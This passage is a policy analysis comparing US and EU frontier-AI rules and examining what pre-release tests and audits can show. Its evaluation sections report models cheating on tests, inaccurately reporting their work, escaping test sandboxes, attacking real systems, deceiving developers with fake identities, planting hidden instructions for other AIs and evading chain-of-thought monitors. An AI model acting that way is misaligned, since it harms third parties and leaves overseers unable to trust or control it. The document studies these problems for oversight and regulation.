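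The FRONTIER Act does more at this stage. A must have registered before training the model and must send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries. More usefully, A's licensed verifier must also assess risks from internal use, so it could ask to examine the model on 1 December, three months before customers get it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend that internal use in an emergency.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have asked for the model's code and weights during training. Warner's bill requires nothing until 16 January, when A's staff will have used the model for 46 days. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no duty tied to internal use.

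Suppose that on 10 December the model escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The California and New York laws count loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so A would have to report the break-in to those states only on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act requires no injury, so if A learned of the escape the same day, its report would be due by 13 December. If the EU rules cover the model, the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would be 15 December.

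### What must be ready by 1 March 2028

The three states require A to publish a release report with summaries of its risk assessments. California and New York allow A to publish it at release, and Illinois probably does too, although LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the reports as coming before deployment. One document should satisfy all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because companies will offer the same models everywhere. None of the laws requires an outsider to see the model before 1 March, since Illinois's first annual audit can come later in the year.

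The FRONTIER Act also requires a release report by 1 March. The House text calls for the report's summaries to be machine-readable, so A might need to publish a data file alongside the usual PDF. The verifier's last report could date from 1 October 2027, before A had finished training the model, and the next would be due on 1 April. If Congress had passed the bill as late as 1 March 2027, A would not need a verifier yet, but it would need its framework and first auditor in place by the day of release.

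The testing bills set earlier dates. Under the 45-day bill, federal reviewers must have access by 16 January, a Sunday, so A would in practice hand over the model by Friday, 14 January. Warner's earlier 21-day bill would give the National Security Agency access by 9 February. S. 2938 sets no fixed date, but A cannot release the model until it has given the Energy Department whatever the department has asked for.

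In Europe, A must approve its Framework by 16 February. If A gives its outside evaluators 20 business days and wants them to finish on 29 February, they must start on 2 February. A public call for evaluators, open for 20 business days before that, would have to begin on 5 January. The Model Report must reach the AI Office by 1 March, or by 22 March if A qualifies for the longest delay.

Under Anthropic's draft, as the press describes it, A could release the model on 1 March unless the Commerce Department had persuaded a judge to block the release. None of the eight sets of rules makes A wait for an official to approve the model.

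### A bad test result in February

A's duties then depend largely on what it has promised. For example, its framework might commit it to withhold any model that scores above 50 percent on a virology test until the model's filters pass inspection. If the model scores 60 percent on 20 February and A releases it on 1 March with the filters unfinished, A breaks its own framework and therefore state law. California could fine it up to $1 million, which is small compared with the value of launching on time.

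Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine would grow daily, and the Attorney General or state attorneys general who have opted in to the bill's reporting system could ask a court to order compliance with the framework. Because this framework tells A to withhold the model, such an order would in effect block the release without a finding of imminent catastrophe. This would be a second way to stop a model, besides the Commerce Secretary's emergency power.

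Someone would have to tell the government in time for it to go to court. If A's verifier saw the score and concluded on 21 February that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, its supplemental report would be due by 28 February. A report filed that day would leave the government one full day to get to court. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by 24 February.

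Under Warner's bill, the government testers would have had the model since January and might have found the problem before A did, but they could only warn the company. Under Anthropic's draft, the department could ask a judge for an order, because biological weapons are one of the draft's three grounds for one, but it would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. An EU signatory whose Framework treated such a model as unacceptable would have promised not to proceed, although the AI Office might not see the score until it received the Model Report on release day.

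If A's framework had promised only that executives would consider the score, a federal court would have nothing to enforce, and the emergency powers would be the only option left in the United States.

| Rules | Who is covered | Due by release | Standard of safety | Outside check | Who can stop the release | Maximum penalty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A fully; B base duties | Framework, release report | Developer's own framework | Optional; A must disclose its extent | No one | $1 million per violation; none for B | Covered in framework; summary every three months |
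| RAISE Act (New York) | A fully; B base duties | Framework, release report, ownership filing | Developer's own framework | Optional; A must disclose its extent | No one | $1 million, then $3 million; none for B | As in California, if the model runs in New York |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A fully; B base duties at most | Framework, release report | Developer's own framework | Annual compliance audit | No one named in published summaries | $3 million for repeat violations | Regular summaries |
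| FRONTIER Act | A in top tier; B in base tier | Registration, framework, release report | Own framework; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Annual audit; licensed verifier | Commerce Secretary in an emergency; a court enforcing the framework | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Quarterly summary; verifier's assessment |
| S. 2938 | A and B fully | Material the Energy Department requests | None | Energy Department tests | No one, once the developer has cooperated | No upper limit; minimum $1 million a day | Access on request from start of training |
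| 45-day access bill | Criteria not reported | Access by 16 January | None reported | Federal reviewers | No one reported, after 45 days | Not reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Criteria not reported | Not reported | No foreseeable, imminent risk from three causes | Not reported | Federal judge | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU rules and Code | A and B fully | Notice, Framework, Model Report | Risk acceptable under the developer's own criteria | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | European Commission, usually after release | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covered by the Code; the Act's reach is disputed |

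The maximum EU penalty for A is about $90 million. A violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost more than that if it continued for over 90 days.

### Developer B: the same model with little revenue

Developer B has trained the same model and spent $3 billion on AI over the past 36 months, but earned only $20 million in that time. It might be a young laboratory with wealthy investors and no finished product.

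B easily meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test but not its $50 million revenue test, and a developer must meet both to count as large. B must therefore produce a release report and report safety incidents, but it needs no framework, auditor, verifier or registration. Without a framework, its release report can be little more than a list of languages, uses and contact details. B also sends no quarterly summaries. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against B as well as A, but would be much less likely to know one was needed.

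State law requires about the same of B, with weaker enforcement. The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. The only clear way to take B to court under SB 53 is through its whistleblower protections. These cover employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen enforcement, since its fines of up to $1 million a day also apply to base-tier developers. The sponsors had already broadened the bill's coverage. Future of Privacy Forum notes that their June draft defined even an ordinary frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, which would have left B out completely.

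The EU rules cover B in full because their main threshold is based on compute rather than revenue. B would have to notify the Commission. If it signed the Code, it would also have to write a Framework, file a Model Report, and arrange outside testing or show that an exception applied. If it did not sign, it would have to show another adequate way of complying. Three percent of B's turnover would be less than $1 million, so the higher fixed maximum fine of €15 million would apply, which is most of what B earned in three years. S. 2938 has no revenue test either.

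A spending test would also cover B. New York's law had one until the 2026 amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the law covered frontier models with computing costs above $100 million. B's training run would use about 167 million chip-hours and cost about $330 million at $2 per chip-hour. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a $100 million test, so both states considered rules that would have covered B before settling on rules that mostly don't.

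Legislators had a reason to look at revenue, since California's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company with few customers usually exposes fewer people to its model. But B isn't behind the frontier, and a company that can spend $3 billion can afford to write a framework. Revenue is also a poor guide to dangers that don't depend on paying customers. Thieves could steal B's weights, B could lose control of the model during its own research, or B could publish the weights for free.

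If B's model sells well, B will become a large developer, but only after the release. If it earned $60 million a month from March 2028, it would meet the federal test on 1 April and have 90 days, until 30 June, to publish a framework. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so B would not count as large there until January 2029, ten months after the model went on sale.

Congress could fix most of this by letting either test suffice, or by using spending alone. Outsiders can't easily see what a private company spends, but the same is true of its revenue, and the FRONTIER Act already defines AI spending independently of how a company books it. California could act sooner, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" ones, a description that fits B better than the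 present revenue test does.

### Where the US and EU rules agree and differ

For A, the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code all require a written framework, call for an assessment of the model's dangers and end with a report on the model. The testing bills and Anthropic's draft, as reported, are narrower. CSIS found similar agreement when it compared six state bills, the EU Code, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and an earlier transparency proposal from Anthropic. All nine included writing and publishing a safety framework, and assessing and mitigating risks. All but Anthropic's proposal also covered security measures such as protecting model weights.

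The rules differ more on mitigation than that count shows. California and New York require A to describe how it applies safeguards and to follow that description, while the Code requires A to keep the risk acceptable.

The EU rules also cover smaller models than the US rules do. If A released a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not apply to it.

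A bigger difference for A is that the Code requires it to commit to more in advance. A must set measurable risk levels for the four compulsory risks and justify them to the AI Office. The US texts let A choose its own thresholds, and vague ones would satisfy the state laws.

The evidence also goes to different readers in the United States and Europe. On 1 March, anyone can read A's summaries under California law. The AI Office also receives the full test results and samples of the model's answers that day, but the European public may see nothing. Under the American approach, rival laboratories and reporters can question a doubtful claim, though they often lack the data to settle it. The AI Office has the data but only a limited staff to read it. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining the two approaches, because A would publish its report and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

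Outside evaluation of the model before release is normal under the Code and optional in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act's six-month reporting cycle does not guarantee it.

### One set of documents for both

A could probably meet most of its EU and US duties from one master file. The EU version would be the best starting point, since it needs the most detail, and A could draw its public US report from the same results. It would have to add a few things for the United States, such as the ownership filings and the quarterly summaries. It would also need to give its federal verifier an estimate of the model's benefits, which the bill weighs against the risk.

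Incident reports would stay separate because the definitions and deadlines differ. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule, and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule might qualify. New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither state's law lets its agency accept an EU report in the same way.

The framework is harder to reuse under both sets of rules. Under the Code, A needs precise thresholds, but if it publishes the same text in California, each threshold becomes a promise that the state can enforce. A cautious lawyer might advise A to send a detailed Framework to Brussels and publish a vaguer one in California. California forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but a company that does more than it has publicly promised would be hard to prosecute. Congress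 could remove the incentive by requiring developers to publish, with the usual redactions, any safety framework they file with a foreign regulator.

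## What tests before release can and cannot show

Developer A's file can be no more reliable than the tests behind it, whether it goes to Sacramento, Washington or Brussels. In 2026 several evaluators published detailed accounts of their tests on the newest models. Based on these accounts, a good test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but no available test can rule out that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

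### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It tried to estimate the model's "50 percent time horizon", which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not the model's own running time.

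METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, records each success or failure, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of *h* depends heavily on the longest tasks, because it solves nearly all the short ones.

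GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's test result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

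| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts. None of these is clearly right, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR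 trusts its tasks, and METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

If a company promised in its safety framework to add extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scoring methods. If the framework did not cover cheating, the company could choose a method after seeing the results. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to set their scoring rules before testing.

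METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That main conclusion was a reasonable inference, but it came largely from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the expectation that AI capabilities would follow their gradual long-term trend, rather than from METR's own central measurement.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that every model it examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results. But it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed, and it warns that its methods may become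 less effective as models improve.

### Opposite answers about the same model

The Hugging Face breach raised the question of whether a model given a difficult task will attack systems it has no permission to access. OpenAI built a test for this and ran it without production safeguards. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

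AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, after switching off the filters that normally block hacking. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments that disputed accurate security reviews.

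GPT-6 Astra therefore appeared safer than the other model in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI modeled its test on the Hugging Face breach, and training can remove a known failure without removing related ones. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

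The wording of the instructions also affected the results. According to earlier AISI results in the system card, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A release report could accurately give the rate as 12 percent or 0.4 percent. Even at the lower rate, if customers gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day, it would misbehave about 40 times a day, although the normal filters should stop many of those attacks.

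GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that leaves an agent to work overnight might well send it the same reply, so the result is relevant to real use even if the reply counts as a kind of permission.

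### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. For example, a simulated office may contain implausible names or a password in an unusually convenient place. A model that detects such clues may behave better than it would with real customers, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming to hide an ability that might lead its developer to restrict it.

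In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often reasoned about whether it was being tested, and further experiments showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside of tests.

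Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. These figures may understate the model's awareness of being tested because they count only what it wrote down. Given this high awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how well its conduct matches what people intend).

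A model that knows it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked AISI's simulated targets because it had correctly concluded that they were not real. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers went out of bounds after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real targets for fake ones.

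Evaluators have often looked for signs of awareness or bad intent in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but this is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded reasoning in unrelated text, and it stresses that most of these findings come from tests where researchers asked the model to evade its monitors.

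OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra anyway, partly because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. This argument is somewhat circular. Those results are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test, and reading the model's reasoning was one of the few ways to check that.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice worse conduct too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR does not believe a traditional evaluation before release can settle whether this has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

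### What a failed attack shows

A test of a model's abilities can also miss what the model could do if given more time or a different target. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* in September. The paper reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. The designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, starting from a machine with network access but no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's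 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so.

The two evaluations used different targets, so their results do not contradict each other. AISI's network had no security staff watching it, ran without some Windows protections and lacked recent software patches. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Still, an official who had treated Irregular's September result as the limit of GPT-6 Astra's abilities would have underestimated the model.

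GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An evaluator who stopped every run after 24 hours would have missed more than half of these successes and might have concluded that the model could rarely break in. AISI has found more generally that raising the computing limit in a test changes a model's measured ability. AISI treats its own results as a minimum estimate of capability.

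### Evidence from biology arrives late

A computer can run a hacking test overnight, but testing whether a model helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work takes people and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only ordinary internet resources. Both attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

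In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also suggests that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps an amateur in practice. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a meaningful effect. By a rough calculation, AI could have raised the completion rate by about six percentage points, nearly doubling it.

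The trial's results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and by November 2026 it was selling GPT-6.2. A law that required a new trial for every model might delay each release by more than half a year. If the law accepted the latest published trial instead, developers would rely on evidence about models several generations old. It would be more practical to use trials to find which quick tests best predict success in a laboratory, and then run those tests on each new model.

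### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 122 times and sees no harmful act. If the true chance of a harmful act in each run is *p*, the chance of 122 clean runs is (1 − p)^122. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/122) ≈ 2.4 percent.

If a model commits no harmful acts in 122 test runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate of harmful acts is 2.4 percent. If the rate were higher than that, 122 runs without a harmful act would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore can't confidently exclude a rate of, say, one harmful act in 50 runs.

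Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate bound, so an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs to get it down to 1 in 10,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on the Zero Energy network, those runs would cost about $5 million. With 1,000 running at once and a median of 15.4 hours each, they would take about 19 days. A large developer could afford this, but reviewing the transcripts at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

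Even that bound might be too weak. If customers ran the model on a million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 harmful acts a day. Most might be minor, but the laws address catastrophes, and a single harmful act could cause one.

The calculation also assumes that each run is an independent sample of how people will use the model, which is rarely true. If an evaluator creates 30,000 runs by repeating 50 scenarios, and the model's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, those runs may provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs would. The bound would then be about 6 percent.

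The evaluator must also recognize every harmful act, and the model must behave as it would after release. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects one in half of the 122 runs. Only the other 61 runs can show the misbehavior, so the bound doubles to nearly 5 percent. If the model detects every test, more runs will not expose the misbehavior.

Attackers cause a different problem, because they do not choose requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets around a model's safeguards. An evaluator who tried 30,000 random requests would have a 97 percent chance of finding none that worked, but an attacker who found one could reuse it and share it with others. Skilled testers who search for weaknesses are more likely to find such a request than evaluators who sample at random. But if they find nothing, no formula can convert that result into a probability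 that the next attacker will also fail.

### When testing itself does harm

The figure of 122 runs comes from an actual AISI evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. AISI had given the agents internet access to test them under realistic conditions, and it had turned off some of their safety filters.

Simon Willison, a software developer who reviewed the technical report, notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 caused most of the incidents and GPT-5.6 Sol caused a few. In one case, an agent submitted a change to a public software project that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. Willison was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the network, but not that they attacked real targets without that isolation.

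OpenAI and Anthropic had similar problems with their own tests, including the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's models reached three outside organizations after someone misconfigured a third party's test environment and left it connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

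Evaluators have to balance realism against safety. Testing a model on the open internet can hurt real people, but a model in a closed simulation may detect that it is in one. A law that required more testing without setting rules for containment could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Evaluators could block internet access by default, provide local copies of the software an agent is likely to need, and allow outside connections only to approved addresses. AISI announced security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that more work remained.

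Monitoring helps too, but someone has to act on the alert quickly. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A delay that long could matter, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on the Zero Energy network took just over five hours.

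### A test that stopped a release

In late September, internal safety tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reports that it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized actions.

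No American law required this decision, and it delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, so it is good evidence that internal tests can change what a company does. But OpenAI had just paused much of its work on its most capable models because of the 20 September incident, which involved a different model, and that may have influenced the decision.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The fault may have been less severe in GPT-6.2, but without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved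 or OpenAI accepted a lower standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He is right that the same score is weaker evidence when a model recognizes more tests, but this does not show that the model behaves worse in practice.

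### Which legal findings tests can support

Tests are best at showing that a capability is present. If a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, one confirmed success is enough to trigger them. Tests can also prove that a safeguard fails, if another tester can repeat the method. Such results could provide much of the evidence for stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, but the Commerce Secretary would still have to show that the danger was imminent and large enough to count as catastrophic.

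Tests are less reliable for showing that one model is at least as safe as another, which a developer must show to use the EU Code's main exception from outside testing. OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within bounds would have supported that conclusion for GPT-6 Astra, while AISI's would have contradicted it. A regulator should therefore ask for results from several kinds of test, including at least one that the developer did not design.

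Tests provide much weaker support for a finding that a risk is absent or acceptably low. They can make such a finding plausible when a model fails by a wide margin. If skilled testers retrain a model and give it good tools and plenty of time, but it still can't complete the first of ten steps in an attack, it probably can't complete the whole attack. The newest models no longer fail cybersecurity tests by such a margin, so their developers have to rely on safeguards. Tests in which the safeguards hold can't measure the chance that a determined attacker will get past them.

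Standards such as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", the EU Code's "acceptable" risk and the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks require a judgment beyond the test results. An official can make that judgment, as officials do for dams and nuclear plants, but should not treat a clean test result as proof of safety. Legislators could make the judgment easier to check by requiring each release report to state how many runs evaluators made, what limits they set on time and computing power, how they scored cheating, and how often the model appeared to recognize the test.

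## Who checks compliance, with what access and how fast

A release report, however detailed, is the developer's own account of its tests. An outsider needs to see the underlying records to verify it, and no audit duty in force in the United States yet gives anyone that access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators under agreements the companies negotiated themselves, and California adopted the country's first rules on who may audit AI. These new arrangements already show several problems that a federal audit duty would face.

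### A framework that its author interprets

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The company classed the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but chose to treat it as if it did.

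The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework called for special safeguards at the High level against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

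OpenAI denied this. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, but that indirect tests and its own experts' judgment showed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

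The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by 4 December it had apparently not announced any action over the release.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked whether the tests supported the claim about autonomy. The argument about wording is harder to settle, because the company wrote the sentence and can claim to know what it meant. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could have reported either that OpenAI had "substantially complied" with its framework or that there was a material deviation, depending on whether the auditor accepted the company's reading.

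Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The Under Secretary of Commerce could apply the same principle to safety frameworks by holding a company to the stricter reasonable reading until it clarifies the text. Any clarification would apply only to models that the company starts testing afterwards. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have narrowed its commitment, but only before it knew whether GPT-5.3-Codex would trigger the safeguards. A company that made an honest drafting mistake might have to apply an unnecessary safeguard to one model, but that burden seems modest.

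### What outside evaluators get to see

Evaluators have mostly had to accept whatever access a developer offered, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to campaign for independent audits, according to Fortune (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he published with more than 30 coauthors, argues that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

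The paper defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit should also cover internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would withstand attempts at deception. According to The Decoder, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models.

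Anthropic's new arrangement with METR probably goes beyond that. In October the company gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

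OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developer, whether strong tests can bring out such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. This is not a compliance audit, because Apollo could confirm all of OpenAI's claims on these points without learning whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework.

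| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio and others, at Anthropic's lowest tier | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Evaluator may publish without approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, for six researchers | No veto; Anthropic may request limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence |
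| Auditor under the FRONTIER Act | Records, systems and staff, as reasonably necessary for a yearly audit | Developer publishes a redacted report |
| Verifier (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, systems and staff, on request | Government gets the report at once; developer publishes a redacted copy |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The terms Mowshowitz quotes support that criticism. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team that her group skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it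 limits the report's conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to access. Under the House text, a very large developer that refused its verifier access would owe up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to cooperate. The bill's access clauses list materials, records, personnel and systems, but they don't mention model weights or versions of a model without safeguards. Its clause on state law does mention access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results", so a developer could argue that Congress deliberately left weights out of the access clauses.

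That argument could delay a verifier for months, though it would probably fail because the access clauses also cover all other information reasonably necessary for the work. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the longer list into the access clauses and adding the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

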